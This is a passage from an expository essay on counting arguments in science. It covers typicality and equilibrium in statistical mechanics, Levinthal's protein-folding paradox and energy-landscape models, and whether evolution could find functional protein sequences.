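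Frigg has more hope for an argument that includes the dynamics. It adds the premise that the system's *Hamiltonian*, the function that gives each state's energy and so determines the motion, is typical among all Hamiltonians. Frigg takes this to mean that the motion is chaotic. The argument then needs three conjectures: that the chaotic regions form a connected web, that the web fills most of the space, and that the system spends time in each part of the web in proportion to its volume. Goldstein and Zanghì told Frigg that they had intended something like this and would not endorse the other two arguments. The 2010 chapter is more pessimistic and concludes that no version succeeds as its proponents have stated it, partly because nobody has specified which dynamics are "ridiculously special".

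### Typical dynamics

One way to specify them is to weaken ergodicity. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, call a system *epsilon-ergodic* if it is ergodic except on a region that takes up at most a very small fraction ε of the volume. Outside that region, the system spends nearly all its time in equilibrium, because equilibrium fills nearly all the volume.

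In *Demystifying Typicality*, Frigg and Werndl argue that such dynamics are themselves typical. They start from the Lennard-Jones formula for the energy of two molecules at a distance r,

U(r) = 4D[(ρ/r)^12 − (ρ/r)^6]

where D is the depth of the attraction and ρ is the distance at which the energy is zero. The formula describes argon, krypton and several other gases well, but no experiment can show that it is exactly right. Frigg and Werndl therefore consider all small, smooth changes to it, and claim that the resulting motion is typically epsilon-ergodic at the energies of gases.

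"Typically" has a new meaning here because there is no standard way to assign volumes to sets of functions. Frigg and Werndl use a topological definition, under which a property is typical if the exceptions form a *meagre* set. Meagre sets are sparse in a precise sense but can be large by other standards. For example, some meagre sets of numbers between 0 and 1 have a total length of 1, the same as the whole interval. So counting possible dynamics raises the same question about measures as counting states.

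The evidence for the claim comes from simulations. Lennard-Jones particles appear to move epsilon-ergodically at the energies of gases, and several studies suggest that they reach equilibrium in less than a thousandth of a second. Most of the studies also find an energy threshold below which the motion becomes at least partly regular, but at those energies the substance is a solid. Frigg and Werndl acknowledge that the simulations do not prove the claim.

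Their final step needs more support than they give it. The exceptional region has to be small compared with the starting macrostate, so they divide ε by the volume of that macrostate and assume that the result is still small. But for 10^20 particles in the left half of a box, the starting macrostate is only 1 part in 2^(10^20) of the space. An exceptional region of one part in 10^1,000 would be far larger and could contain all of it. No simulation could show that ε is small enough to exclude this. The argument therefore needs a further assumption about the dynamics, that the exceptions do not cluster where the gas starts. This is very plausible for an ordinary gas.

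Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert defended the typicality account in a 2015 article, *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*. They take the account to claim that nearly all microstates in the starting macrostate evolve towards equilibrium, not that equilibrium attracts anything. They argue that the enormous difference in volume explains why this doesn't require finely tuned motion, but they accept that the volumes alone do not prove that it happens.

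Defenders and critics both accept that equilibrium fills nearly all the space and that some dynamics would keep a gas out of it. They disagree about who has the burden of proof. The defenders have a good case for gases, where the target is so large that almost any disorderly motion will reach it. But their case depends on being able to recognise special dynamics, and experts have been wrong about that.

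### A chain that did not spread its energy

Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou planned a test of spreading in the summer of 1952 and ran it the following summer on the MANIAC I, an early computer at Los Alamos. *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* (Fermi, Pasta and Ulam, 1955) describes a line of 64 particles with spring-like forces between neighbours. The report lists Tsingou among those who did the work but not as an author, and *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady* (2008) proposed naming the problem after her too.

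An ideal spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches. A chain of ideal springs has *normal modes*, wave patterns that each keep their own energy forever, so the energy cannot spread. The team added a weak extra force to let the modes exchange energy. In one version, the acceleration of particle n is

(xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁) + α[(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²]

where xₙ is the particle's displacement and α is the strength of the extra force. The simulation began with all the energy in one or a few long waves. Statistical mechanics predicts *equipartition*, in which every mode has the same share of the energy on average. According to *1953* (2023), Fermi wanted to find out how long this would take.

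Counting states makes equipartition look inevitable. If the extra force is weak and there are n modes, the fraction of states with at least 97% of the energy in the longest wave is about 0.03^(n−1). Even for 32 modes, half the number of particles in the report's chain, this fraction is about 6 in 10^48.

The energy first moved into other modes but then came back. *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"* reports that after 157 periods of the longest wave, all but 3% of the energy had returned to that wave. Another review, *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam problem*, describes the flow reversing after about 1,000 periods, with a loss of about 2%. In both accounts, the chain returned to a kind of state that a random draw would essentially never produce. A simulation that stopped early would have seemed to confirm the counting argument.

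One explanation is that when the extra force is weak, the chain behaves much like a nearby system whose equations have exact, regular solutions. *Exact discrete resonances in the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou system* (2018) describes this explanation and another line of work, in which resonances between waves slowly carry the energy towards equipartition. A stronger extra force or more energy destroys the recurrence, and the chain then reaches equilibrium as expected. But according to *Thermalization of Classical Weakly Nonintegrable Many-Body Systems* (2022), nobody had yet seen the chain reach equilibrium with the original settings, almost 70 years later.

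The chain's motion did not spread over the space in the time available, even though the team had chosen the chain as a simple model of how a crystal approaches equilibrium. This failure did not come from the choice of measure, since the chain conserves energy and obeys Liouville's theorem, or from anything steering the chain towards a target. An argument that relies on spreading therefore needs evidence about how long spreading takes, and the size of the target does not provide it.

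### The count run backwards

Even when a gas spreads perfectly, counting microstates gives the wrong answer about its past. Suppose someone confines 100 particles to the left half of a box and removes the partition just before noon. At noon, 70 particles are still on the left. Nearly all microstates with 70 on the left lead to a more even split a little later, so the count correctly predicts the gas's future.

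But Josef Loschmidt pointed out to Boltzmann that the laws of mechanics also allow any possible history to run backwards, with every velocity reversed. Reversing the velocities preserves state-space volume and leaves 70 particles on the left, so nearly all of the same microstates also had a more even split a little earlier. According to the count, the gas was probably close to equilibrium before noon and drifted into an uneven state by chance.

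Frigg's general argument is that if fewer than a fraction ε of the microstates in a macrostate move on to lower entropy, then by time-reversal symmetry fewer than ε came from lower entropy. More than 1 − 2ε must therefore have come from higher entropy and move on to higher entropy.

The philosopher David Albert's remedy is to count only the microstates compatible with the low-entropy start. By Liouville's theorem, the states that began with all 100 particles on the left still fill only 2^−100 of the space at noon. The states with 70 particles on the left fill about 3 × 10^25 times as much, so at most one in 3 × 10^25 of them began with all 100 there. In principle, those few could all be exceptions to what nearly all the others do, so the dynamics again determine whether they go on to higher entropy.

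The low-entropy start also needs an explanation. In a laboratory, someone creates it by pushing the gas into one half of the box, which raises the entropy elsewhere. Goldstein traces the sources of low entropy back through sunlight to the early universe. Roger Penrose estimated that the universe's possible starting states fill about one part in 10^(10^123) of the available volume of state space.

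A chance fluctuation is unlikely to explain how the universe reached such a state, because a fluctuation just large enough to produce the present would be far more common than one that also produced an ordered past. Richard Feynman argued that if the present had come from a fluctuation, we would have no reason to expect the next fossil to resemble the ones already found, yet it does. He concluded that physics needs the ordered past as an additional assumption. Goldstein hopes that this assumption can be a natural one because of gravity. Unlike an ordinary gas, matter that attracts itself has more entropy when it clumps, so a universe that began with its matter at rest and evenly spread would have started with very low entropy.

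## Checking for a bias along the path: Levinthal's paradox

A protein chain can lose energy to the surrounding water, so Liouville's theorem does not stop it from folding. Its states can gather in a small region, like those of the ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl or the guesses in Flint's square-root program. Whether they gather within seconds around one shape out of an astronomical number depends on whether anything along the way favours that shape.

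### Levinthal's estimate

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape depends mainly on how the chain rotates at each of them. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids with 300 such rotations. If each rotation can take ten distinguishable values, the chain has 10^300 possible shapes. Proteins fold in a few seconds, and Levinthal estimated that a chain could try at most about 10^8 shapes in that time, or one in every 10^292 of the possible shapes.

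Levinthal had refolded proteins in his own laboratory, so he knew that folding was possible and concluded that proteins do not search at random. In his view, short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the folding of the rest. Levinthal (1968), in *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?*, had already proposed a "pathway", a definite sequence of events that carries the chain from its unfolded state to its *native* structure, the shape in which it works.

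Levinthal also suspected that the native structure need not be the one with the lowest energy, as long as it lies in an energy valley deep enough for it to survive ordinary disturbances. His evidence included an enzyme that refolded fastest at 37 °C but, once folded, was stable up to 90 °C. A mutant version refolded only below 37 °C, yet was just as stable once folded. So a structure can be very stable at temperatures where the protein can hardly fold into it. This is weaker evidence about single chains than it seems, because the slow step in this enzyme turned out to be the joining of two chains.

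Later writers turned the estimate into a paradox. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives a standard version. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds with three possible states each, so it has 3^100 configurations, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all at 10^13 per second would take about 10^27 years. *Protein folding problem* (Finkelstein, Bogatyreva and colleagues, 2022) gives a range from 10^10 to 10^180 years for 100 amino acids, depending on whether each has two possible conformations or a hundred. The choice of state space changes the answer by 170 orders of magnitude, but a random search would take far too long at either end of the range, so the mistake must be in the assumption that the chain searches at random.

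### A chain of independent bonds

Zwanzig and colleagues calculated what happens to the folding time if wrong bonds cost energy. Their model has four parts:

1. Each of the chain's N bonds is either right, as in the native structure, or wrong. There are ν ways to be wrong, which the model lumps together.
2. A wrong bond becomes right at a rate k₁ and a right bond becomes wrong at a rate k₀, whatever the other bonds are doing.
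3. A wrong bond has an energy that is higher by U. This fixes the ratio of the two rates, K = k₀/k₁ = νe^(−U/kT). Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of a thermal jolt.
4. The protein has folded when all N bonds are right at the same moment for the first time.

In the long run, each bond is right for a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time. Because the bonds are independent, all N are right together for a fraction 1/(1 + K)^N of the time. A visit to this perfect state ends as soon as any of the N bonds goes wrong, so it lasts 1/(Nk₀) on average. For such short visits to make up that fraction of the time, the average wait between them must be about

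τ ≈ (1 + K)^N / (Nk₀)

The time to fold hardly depends on where the chain starts, because even a nearly folded chain will probably move away from the folded state before reaching it.

Zwanzig and colleagues set N = 100, ν = 2 and k₁ = 10^9 per second. If wrong bonds cost nothing, K is 2 and k₀ is 2 × 10^9 per second. The folding time is then 5 × 10^47 divided by 2 × 10^11 per second, which is about 8 × 10^28 years. An energy cost changes this drastically:

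| Energy cost of a wrong bond | K | Average folding time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | 0.74 | 390,000 years |
| 2 kT | 0.27 | 1 second |
| 3 kT | 0.10 | 1.5 microseconds |

If correct bonds never become incorrect, the folding time falls to about 5 nanoseconds. Zwanzig and colleagues treat Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, which assembles a line from *Hamlet*, as an example of this limit.

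A small bias has a large effect because it changes 1 + K, which is raised to the power N. With an energy penalty of 2 kT, 1 + K falls from 3 to 1.27. That is a factor of only 2.36 per bond, but over 100 bonds it becomes 2.36^100, or about 2 × 10^37. If we write (1 + K)^N as e^(N ln(1 + K)), the exponent falls from 110 to 24.

The time still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With the same bias of 2 kT, a chain of 200 bonds would take about 380 years to fold, so longer chains need a stronger bias.

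A bias of 2 kT carries the chain only part of the way to the perfect state. When S of the N bonds are wrong, wrong bonds turn right at a total rate of Sk₁ and right bonds go wrong at a total rate of (N − S)k₀. The two rates balance when S is NK/(1 + K), which is 67 wrong bonds without a bias and 21 with a bias of 2 kT. With that bias, the chain quickly gets down to about 21 wrong bonds and then has to wait for a rare fluctuation that puts them all right. The perfect state then lasts about 37 picoseconds. Keeping all 100 bonds right half of the time would take a bias of about 5.7 kT per wrong bond.

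### Why independent bonds are not enough

*Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory* (Plotkin and Onuchic, 2002) compares this kind of model with measurements of barnase, a bacterial enzyme with about 110 amino acids. Its folded state is more stable than its unfolded state by only about 20 kT, or 0.18 kT per amino acid. If every amino acid fluctuated independently with this stability, each would be in its native position 55% of the time, so only about 60 would be in place at any moment. The whole chain would take about a billion years to fold. Folding in a millisecond would require about eight times the measured stability.

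Zwanzig and colleagues' example has the same problem. The energy penalty of 2 kT for an incorrect bond is partly offset because each bond has two incorrect states and only one correct state. The net stability is U − kT ln ν, or 1.3 kT per bond, which adds up to 131 kT for the chain, more than six times the figure for barnase.

The model shows that a modest bias removes the paradox in principle, which is all it was meant to do. In a real protein, though, the parts have to cooperate. For example, burying three water-repelling amino acids together hides more surface than adding up the pairs would suggest. Cooperation lets a protein hold a definite shape even though its total stability is small. But if cooperation were so strong that the energy did not fall until every amino acid was in place, nothing would guide the chain towards that state, and it would have to search at random.

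### Golf courses and funnels

Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, explain folding with an *energy landscape*, which assigns an energy, including the effects of the surrounding water, to every shape of the chain and puts similar shapes next to each other. Levinthal's landscape is like a flat golf course where a ball rolls at random until it falls into the only hole. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, remark that a course with room for 2^100 holes would be much bigger than the solar system.

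Dill and Chan instead propose a funnel, in which the energy falls towards the native structure from almost everywhere and the number of available shapes shrinks on the way down. They compare unfolded chains to skiers scattered over a mountainside, who all reach the same valley by different routes. They regard the paradox as a misconception, because many physical systems with about 10^23 degrees of freedom still reach their stable states in a reasonable time.

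A drawing of a funnel can make this look too easy. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, points out that the funnel's narrowing may be trivial. Far fewer shapes share 90% of the native structure's contacts than share 10%, so even the golf course narrows in this sense. For fast folding, the energy must fall enough to offset most of the entropy the chain loses.

Karplus and two colleagues tested the idea with chains of 27 beads on a cubic lattice, each with about 10^16 possible configurations. Of 200 chains with random interactions, at least 30 reached their native state in about 5 × 10^7 steps, so each of them visited at most one configuration in 200 million. Ivankov and Finkelstein report that model chains fold quickly to the lowest-energy state if it lies at least a few kilocalories per mole below the competing states (one kilocalorie per mole is about 1.7 kT at room temperature).

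These simulations show that a bias can replace an exhaustive search, but they don't show that real proteins have simple funnels. Karplus wrote in 1997 that there was no direct evidence of such a funnel in any specific protein, and that other explanations could usually account for the same experimental results.

### Kinetic traps and frustration

Real landscapes are also rugged. A *kinetic trap* is a valley above the lowest one, and a chain that falls into it has to break some of its contacts before it can move on. Dill and Chan suggest that this happens in lysozyme from hen's eggs, where some molecules fold quickly and others form one part of the structure fast and another part slowly. They also suggest that "chaperone" proteins in cells free trapped chains by pulling them apart so that they can try folding again. Finkelstein and colleagues dispute this for GroEL, the most studied chaperone.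 They say it keeps unfolded chains from clumping together but does not speed up folding overall.

Traps form because a chain cannot satisfy all its interactions at once, which is called *frustration*. Bringing together two parts that attract each other may also force together two that repel. In a chain with a random sequence of amino acids, many very different shapes have nearly the same low energy, and no overall slope leads towards any of them. Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997), in *Theory of Protein Folding*, describe natural proteins as *minimally frustrated*. Their native contacts stabilize them more than random contacts would, which tilts the rugged energy landscape towards the native structure.

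Two temperatures show whether the tilt is large enough. One is the *glass temperature*, T_G, below which a chain gets stuck in whatever low valley it happens to be in. Onuchic and colleagues estimate it by treating the energies of the compact shapes as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation Δ:

1. If there are Ω shapes, their total entropy is S₀ = k log Ω.
2. At temperature T, the chain mostly occupies shapes with an energy about Δ²/kT below the mean. Such shapes are rarer, so the remaining entropy is S₀ − Δ²/(2kT²).
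3. This falls to zero at T_G = Δ/√(2kS₀). At that point the chain has run out of low-energy shapes to move between.

The other is the *folding temperature*, T_F, at which the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. A protein needs T_F above T_G so that, at some temperatures, the native structure is stable and the chain can still move freely enough to reach it.

Plotkin and Onuchic estimate the ratio T_F/T_G for the milk protein α-lactalbumin. When compact but disordered, this chain takes between a thousandth of a second and ten seconds to rearrange, compared with about a billionth of a second for small structures in a free chain. From this slowdown they get a ratio of 1.4 to 1.9. A calculation that allows for similar shapes having similar energies gives only about 1.1, and they think the true value is probably in between.

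This requires little extra stability. If x is the ratio T_F/T_G, the native structure's energy must lie (1 + x²)/(2x) times as far below the mean as the lowest energy of a scrambled chain. For x = 1.65, this factor is 1.13, so the native structure needs to be only about 13% further below the mean. That is enough because the extra depth comes from many contacts that also guide the chain as it folds.

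### Pathways, funnels or a growing nucleus

Researchers still disagree about what resolves the paradox. *Decoding How Proteins Fold* (2025) lists a dozen papers that propose solutions. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* credits the funnel with resolving it, whereas Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that funnels alone do not resolve it.

Their objection concerns proteins at a temperature, or in a solution, where the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. Proteins still fold there, although the free energy, which combines energy and entropy, is no lower at the end than at the start. The chain has to cross a free-energy barrier in between. The height of that barrier determines how long folding takes, and a picture of a slope does not show it.

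To find it, they look at unfolding, which must follow the same routes in reverse under these conditions. They imagine a compact native part that shrinks as the rest of the chain comes loose, so in folding, this part is a nucleus that grows. Each amino acid that joins the nucleus loses entropy and gains energy from its neighbours. The energy gain falls short only at the surface, where some of the neighbours are still missing. The barrier therefore grows with the surface of the nucleus, not with its volume, and for a chain of L amino acids the folding time is about

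t ≈ 10 nanoseconds × exp[(1 ± 0.5)L^(2/3)]

The range covers simple and complicated structures. For 100 amino acids, L^(2/3) is 21.5, which gives times from half a millisecond to about 12 days. When the native structure is more stable by 20 kT, the corrected formula gives times from about 9 microseconds to 7 seconds. The original formula fits the observed range, and the logarithms of its estimates correlate at about 0.69 with those of the measured times. The theory also implies that single compact units of more than about 500 amino acids would fold too slowly, and biologists do not observe such units. Larger proteins consist of several units that fold more or less separately.

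Ivankov and Finkelstein also describe a search over a coarser list of possibilities. Suppose that a chain only has to find the right packing of its helices and strands, and that each packing quickly settles into its best detailed shape. Then a chain of 100 amino acids has at most about 2 × 10^14 packings to try, which would take less than a month at 10 nanoseconds each. Most of Levinthal's number disappears because there is still a bias within each packing, where the local energy favors the best detailed shape.

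Levinthal's idea of a definite pathway also has modern defenders. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that swap hydrogen atoms for deuterium, or the reverse, to show which parts of a protein become protected from this exchange first. Cytochrome c and ribonuclease H each folded through a consistent sequence of intermediate structures. In the *foldon* model, groups of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold as units, and each unit makes the next one possible. Bustamante and colleagues worry that a landscape with many routes would have many traps. They consider the controversy unresolved, and the experiments that support foldons cover only a few proteins.

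The check does not depend on which of these mechanisms is right, because they all need a bias in the energy, as Karplus points out. A nucleus or a foldon can guide the rest of the chain only if it is stable enough to last. The disagreement is about whether the bias acts along many routes or a few, and how closely the drop in energy offsets the loss of entropy as the chain folds.

### Where the slope comes from

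Most chains of amino acids have no such slope. There are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and Onuchic and colleagues think that only a small subset can fold. In his 1969 talk, Levinthal also thought that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would probably not need to fold into a unique shape. The random lattice chains are a partial exception. At least 15% of them folded, but they had only 27 beads and a simple geometry.

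Many of Plotkin and Onuchic's estimates of the glass temperature are well below body temperature, so a chain with a typical random sequence would wander from shape to shape without being stable in any of them. Even if it could freeze at body temperature, it would have between 300 and 10,000 valleys to freeze in, so only about one molecule in a thousand would end up in the useful one.

So natural selection must have produced the funnel, but it may not have selected for folding directly. In *Funnel-like protein energy landscapes emerge from functional evolution under thermal fluctuations*, Maruyama and Kikuchi (2026) studied chains of 20 amino acids, drawn from four types, on a flat square lattice. They defined a sequence's fitness as the probability that, at a given temperature, the chain contains a small arrangement of amino acids representing an enzyme's active site. This definition includes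 neither a native structure nor the ability to fold.

At an intermediate temperature, sequences with high fitness were very rare, but the 100 fittest all had funnel-like landscapes. There were only four kinds of native structure among 500 fit sequences. At a temperature ten times lower, high fitness was common and the landscapes were mostly rugged, with 187 different native structures among 200 fit sequences.

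Maruyama and Kikuchi attribute the difference to temperature. A warm chain keeps moving among many low-energy shapes, so it is fit only if nearly all of them contain the active site. This rules out sequences with strong competing shapes. A cold chain stays in its lowest-energy states, so the rest of its landscape hardly affects its fitness. Evolution can reach the rare sequences, since 2 of 40 simulated populations found the fittest one. But the model uses short, two-dimensional chains and calculates equilibrium probabilities without simulating folding. It shows how selection for function can create a funnel, but it doesn't establish that this happened in the history of life.

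### Slopes that lead elsewhere

Even a natural protein may not end in its most stable state. Finkelstein and colleagues describe serpin, a protein of about 400 amino acids that folds into its working shape, works for about half an hour, and then changes into a more stable, inactive shape. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, has a working shape that is less stable than its unfolded state. It needs the help of an extra segment to fold, and after the segment is gone, a high barrier keeps it from unfolding. Many proteins can also clump into amyloid fibres, which can be more stable than the separate folded molecules.

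Finkelstein and colleagues regard such cases as rare exceptions among small proteins. Sorokina, Mushegian and Koonin (2022) are more sceptical. In *Is Protein Folding a Thermodynamically Unfavorable, Active, Energy-Dependent Process?*, they say the evidence that native structures generally have the lowest free energy is far from strong. Finkelstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly two-thirds of soluble bacterial proteins could refold in a test tube and the rest could not. But failure to refold does not show that the native structure is unstable, because the chain may have become trapped or clumped with others.

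There is also a mathematical reason not to expect every landscape to lead to its lowest point. In standard models of proteins, finding the lowest-energy shape is *NP-hard*. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows as a fixed power of the chain's length, and most computer scientists think none exists. A funnel that led every possible sequence to its lowest-energy shape that quickly would provide such a method.

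This result concerns the worst cases, and natural proteins need not be among them. Rose considers the proofs misleading because they apply to models that are too general. Karplus notes that the difficulty disappears if the amino acids can settle into their native positions independently. Zwanzig and colleagues' model makes this assumption, so it leaves out what makes the general problem hard. Their calculation shows how powerful a bias is once it exists, but it gives no reason to expect one in an arbitrary system with many interacting parts.

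### Applying the check

To apply this check to another process, we need to know whether a gradient leads towards the rare outcome, whether it acts at most of the steps, and where it came from. The Zwanzig model shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose that a wrong bond raises the energy by 2 kT at only 90 of the 100 positions. The average folding time then rises from one second to about 50 minutes. If only half of the positions have the bias, it rises to about 30 billion years, although each biased bond is as likely to be right as before. An optimizing process that improves many features of a system can therefore still miss a target that also depends on features the process does not affect.

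Whether a gradient is strong enough depends on the number of alternatives at each step. In this model, an energy penalty of 2 kT is enough for 100 bonds with two wrong states each. With 20 wrong states each, the same penalty would give a K of 2.7, and folding would take longer than in the original model with two wrong states and no bias.

The origin of the bias matters most when nobody can observe the whole path. Biologists can be confident that natural proteins are biased towards their native structures, because sequences without such a bias would rarely have survived selection. Someone who predicts that a new process will reach a rare outcome needs a comparable reason to expect a bias towards it. Selection for a related result may not be enough, since Maruyama and Kikuchi's cold chains became just as good at forming the active site, mostly without acquiring a funnel.

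## Counting sequences in evolution

For natural selection to explain why proteins fold, evolution must have been able to find the rare sequences that do. In the 1960s some scientists doubted that it could have found them, because there are far more possible sequences than life could ever have tried. Their count is misleading for much the same reason as Levinthal's estimate. But a count of RNA sequences predicts very well which shapes natural RNA molecules have.

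### Two arguments from large numbers

*Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) contains the proceedings of a symposium held at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966. There, the MIT engineer Murray Eden compared the number of possible proteins with the number of protein molecules that could ever have existed. A chain of 250 amino acids, each of 20 kinds, can have 20^250 sequences, or about 10^325. To estimate the second number, Eden imagined a layer of cells one centimetre thick covering the Earth for 10 billion years, with the cells 30% protein and each protein lasting one second. He got 10^52; his assumptions actually give about 10^55, but the difference hardly matters here. Even with the larger figure, life could have tried at most about one in 10^270 of the possible sequences, yet that sample contains every useful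 protein there has ever been.

Eden thought evolution could find useful proteins if they were very common, or if strong regularities led it from one useful protein to the next. Eden doubted that useful proteins were common, because most known proteins contain similar proportions of the 20 amino acids, which would be odd if almost any sequence worked.

Eden took two chains of human haemoglobin that are about 120 mutations apart. If every mutation on the shortest path between them were an improvement, the change would take about 2.7 million generations, which Eden found plausible. But a real path would wander, and Eden thought it would be many powers of ten longer, though he could not say how many. The geneticist Sewall Wright objected that the size of the space was largely irrelevant, since a game of twenty questions can identify one answer among a huge number without examining most of them.

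The botanist Frank Salisbury raised a similar worry in *Nature* in 1969. Salisbury wrote that if each gene is as unique as it seems, it is "too unique to come into being by chance mutations", which leaves natural selection nothing to select. According to Internet Infidels' *Bad Science, Worse Philosophy* (2000), Salisbury later put the number of possible genes for a protein of 300 amino acids at 10^600. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* puts the number of possible proteins of that length at 10^390, and no blind search could cover either space.

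### Maynard Smith's word game

The biologist John Maynard Smith replied to Salisbury within months. *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (Maynard Smith, 1970) arranges all possible sequences so that neighbours differ by one amino acid. Evolution moves from one working protein to a neighbour that also works, rather than drawing from the whole space. This is like a game where players change a word one letter at a time and every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (Maynard Smith, 1962) had used the same game several years before the Wistar meeting.

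The game leads to a simple condition. Let N be the number of sequences one mutation away from a working protein, and let f be the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. Working proteins can form a network only if

fN > 1

A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, but the genetic code allows only about 1,000 of them in one step. So f, the fraction of those substitutions that leave the protein working, has to be above about 1/1,000 for a protein to average more than one working neighbour. This limit applies only to the neighbours of working proteins, and working sequences can be far rarer in sequence space as a whole.

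The condition is necessary for a large network, but it doesn't guarantee one. Suppose that a protein works with any amino acid at one position but stops working if any of the other 99 changes. Each working version then has 19 working neighbours, so fN is 19 if we count every substitution, but the network contains only 20 sequences. Maynard Smith also assumed that evolution had happened and inferred what protein space must be like. The argument therefore shows that evolution is possible even if working proteins are extremely rare, but we need other evidence that connected paths exist.

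Some of that evidence comes from the laboratory, where protein engineers routinely start with a protein that does a job badly and search among its neighbours for better ones. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes paths between distantly related proteins, though it uses an AI model trained on protein sequences to predict whether the intermediate proteins would work.

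Even when a path exists, it can be hard to follow. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* revisits the word game and finds that the path from WORD to GENE runs through a densely connected region, while a path from OPUS to ARTS follows a narrow ridge that a population could hardly cross.

### The weasel program

Selection shortens a search enormously if every step in the right direction is an improvement. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that starts from a random string and reaches the target line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The target has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Drawing whole strings at random would take about that many tries to find it. Dawkins's program instead copies the current string repeatedly, with occasional errors, and keeps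 the copy closest to the target.

The reduction in tries is easy to calculate for a simpler version of the program. Each try changes one random character to a different one, and the program keeps the change if more characters are now right. When k characters are wrong, a try has a k/28 chance of picking a wrong character and then a 1/26 chance of making it right. The next improvement therefore takes 728/k tries on average. Adding these up from k = 28 down to k = 1 gives about 2,860 tries.

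The program stores the finished line and compares every string with it, whereas evolution has no target, as Dawkins pointed out. It also counts each correct character as an improvement, even when the string is gibberish, while every step in Maynard Smith's game has to be a real word. If only the complete line counted as an improvement, the search would again take about 10^40 tries. The program therefore shows how much selection can achieve when each step towards the target is an improvement, but it is not evidence that real proteins meet this condition.

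### How often random proteins work

Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak measured how often random proteins bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001) describes their library of 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 random amino acids. They linked each protein to the RNA that encoded it, which made the sequences easier to read afterwards, as *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) explains. They then selected the proteins that bound ATP.

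The library yielded four new kinds of ATP-binding protein. Szostak told ASBMB Today that such proteins make up about one in 10^11 random sequences. That frequency is higher than four in 6 × 10^12, presumably because the selection procedure loses many proteins that work.

If longer proteins bind ATP equally often, about 10^41 of Eden's 10^52 molecules would have done so. Random sampling could therefore have found this function without any path. But one in 10^11 is a hundred million times lower than the one in 1,000 that Maynard Smith's condition requires among the neighbours of a working protein. Evolution by small steps therefore works only if useful sequences are much more common near other useful sequences than elsewhere.

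Keefe and Szostak's experiment did not measure the frequency of complicated enzymes, which may be much rarer. But it tested only one function, so the fraction of sequences that are useful for something must be higher. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* goes much further, calling 20^100 and similar numbers "straw men" and arguing that most of the sequences life has tried are useful in some way. The experiment neither confirms nor rules this out.

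### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another argument against evolution counts possible problems instead of possible sequences. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other on average over all problems. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* concerns a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of scores. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a score. A search method a examines candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and chooses each one using only the candidates and scores it has already seen. If d is a list of the first m scores, then for any two methods a₁ and a₂

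Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every function f from X to Y. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen, such as the best score after m tries, therefore has the same average for every method. Climbing towards better scores does no better than blind search, and neither does moving towards worse ones.

The proof depends entirely on averaging uniformly over functions. If every function counts equally, the scores seen so far are no evidence about the score of any other candidate, so a search cannot learn from experience. Likewise, if every colouring of a flock of ravens were equally likely, seeing some black ravens would be no evidence about the colour of the others.

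The intelligent-design advocate William Dembski used the theorem against evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). Mutation and selection are a search method, so on average they do no better than blind search. Dembski argued that their success must come from information in the *fitness landscape*, the function that gives each sequence its fitness, and that only a designer could have put that information there. Wolpert rejected Dembski's treatment as hopelessly imprecise.

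Dembski's argument also needs to justify the uniform measure over functions, but it does not. In nearly all of these functions, neighbouring sequences have unrelated scores, unlike in real molecules. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, studied RNA molecules 55 units long. A single mutation preserved a molecule's shape about 10^12 times as often as a random sequence would fold into a given shape, on average. Similar sequences tend to fold alike because they share most of their chemical interactions, and this does not require a designer.

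Part of the counting argument still holds, because mutation and selection beat blind search only on landscapes where good sequences tend to be near other good ones. An explanation of evolution's success therefore has to include the fact that chemistry produces such landscapes.

### Common and rare RNA shapes

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, some of which pair up when the chain folds. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's *secondary structure*, or shape for short. Programs can quickly predict the shape from the sequence, so researchers can count both sequences and shapes.

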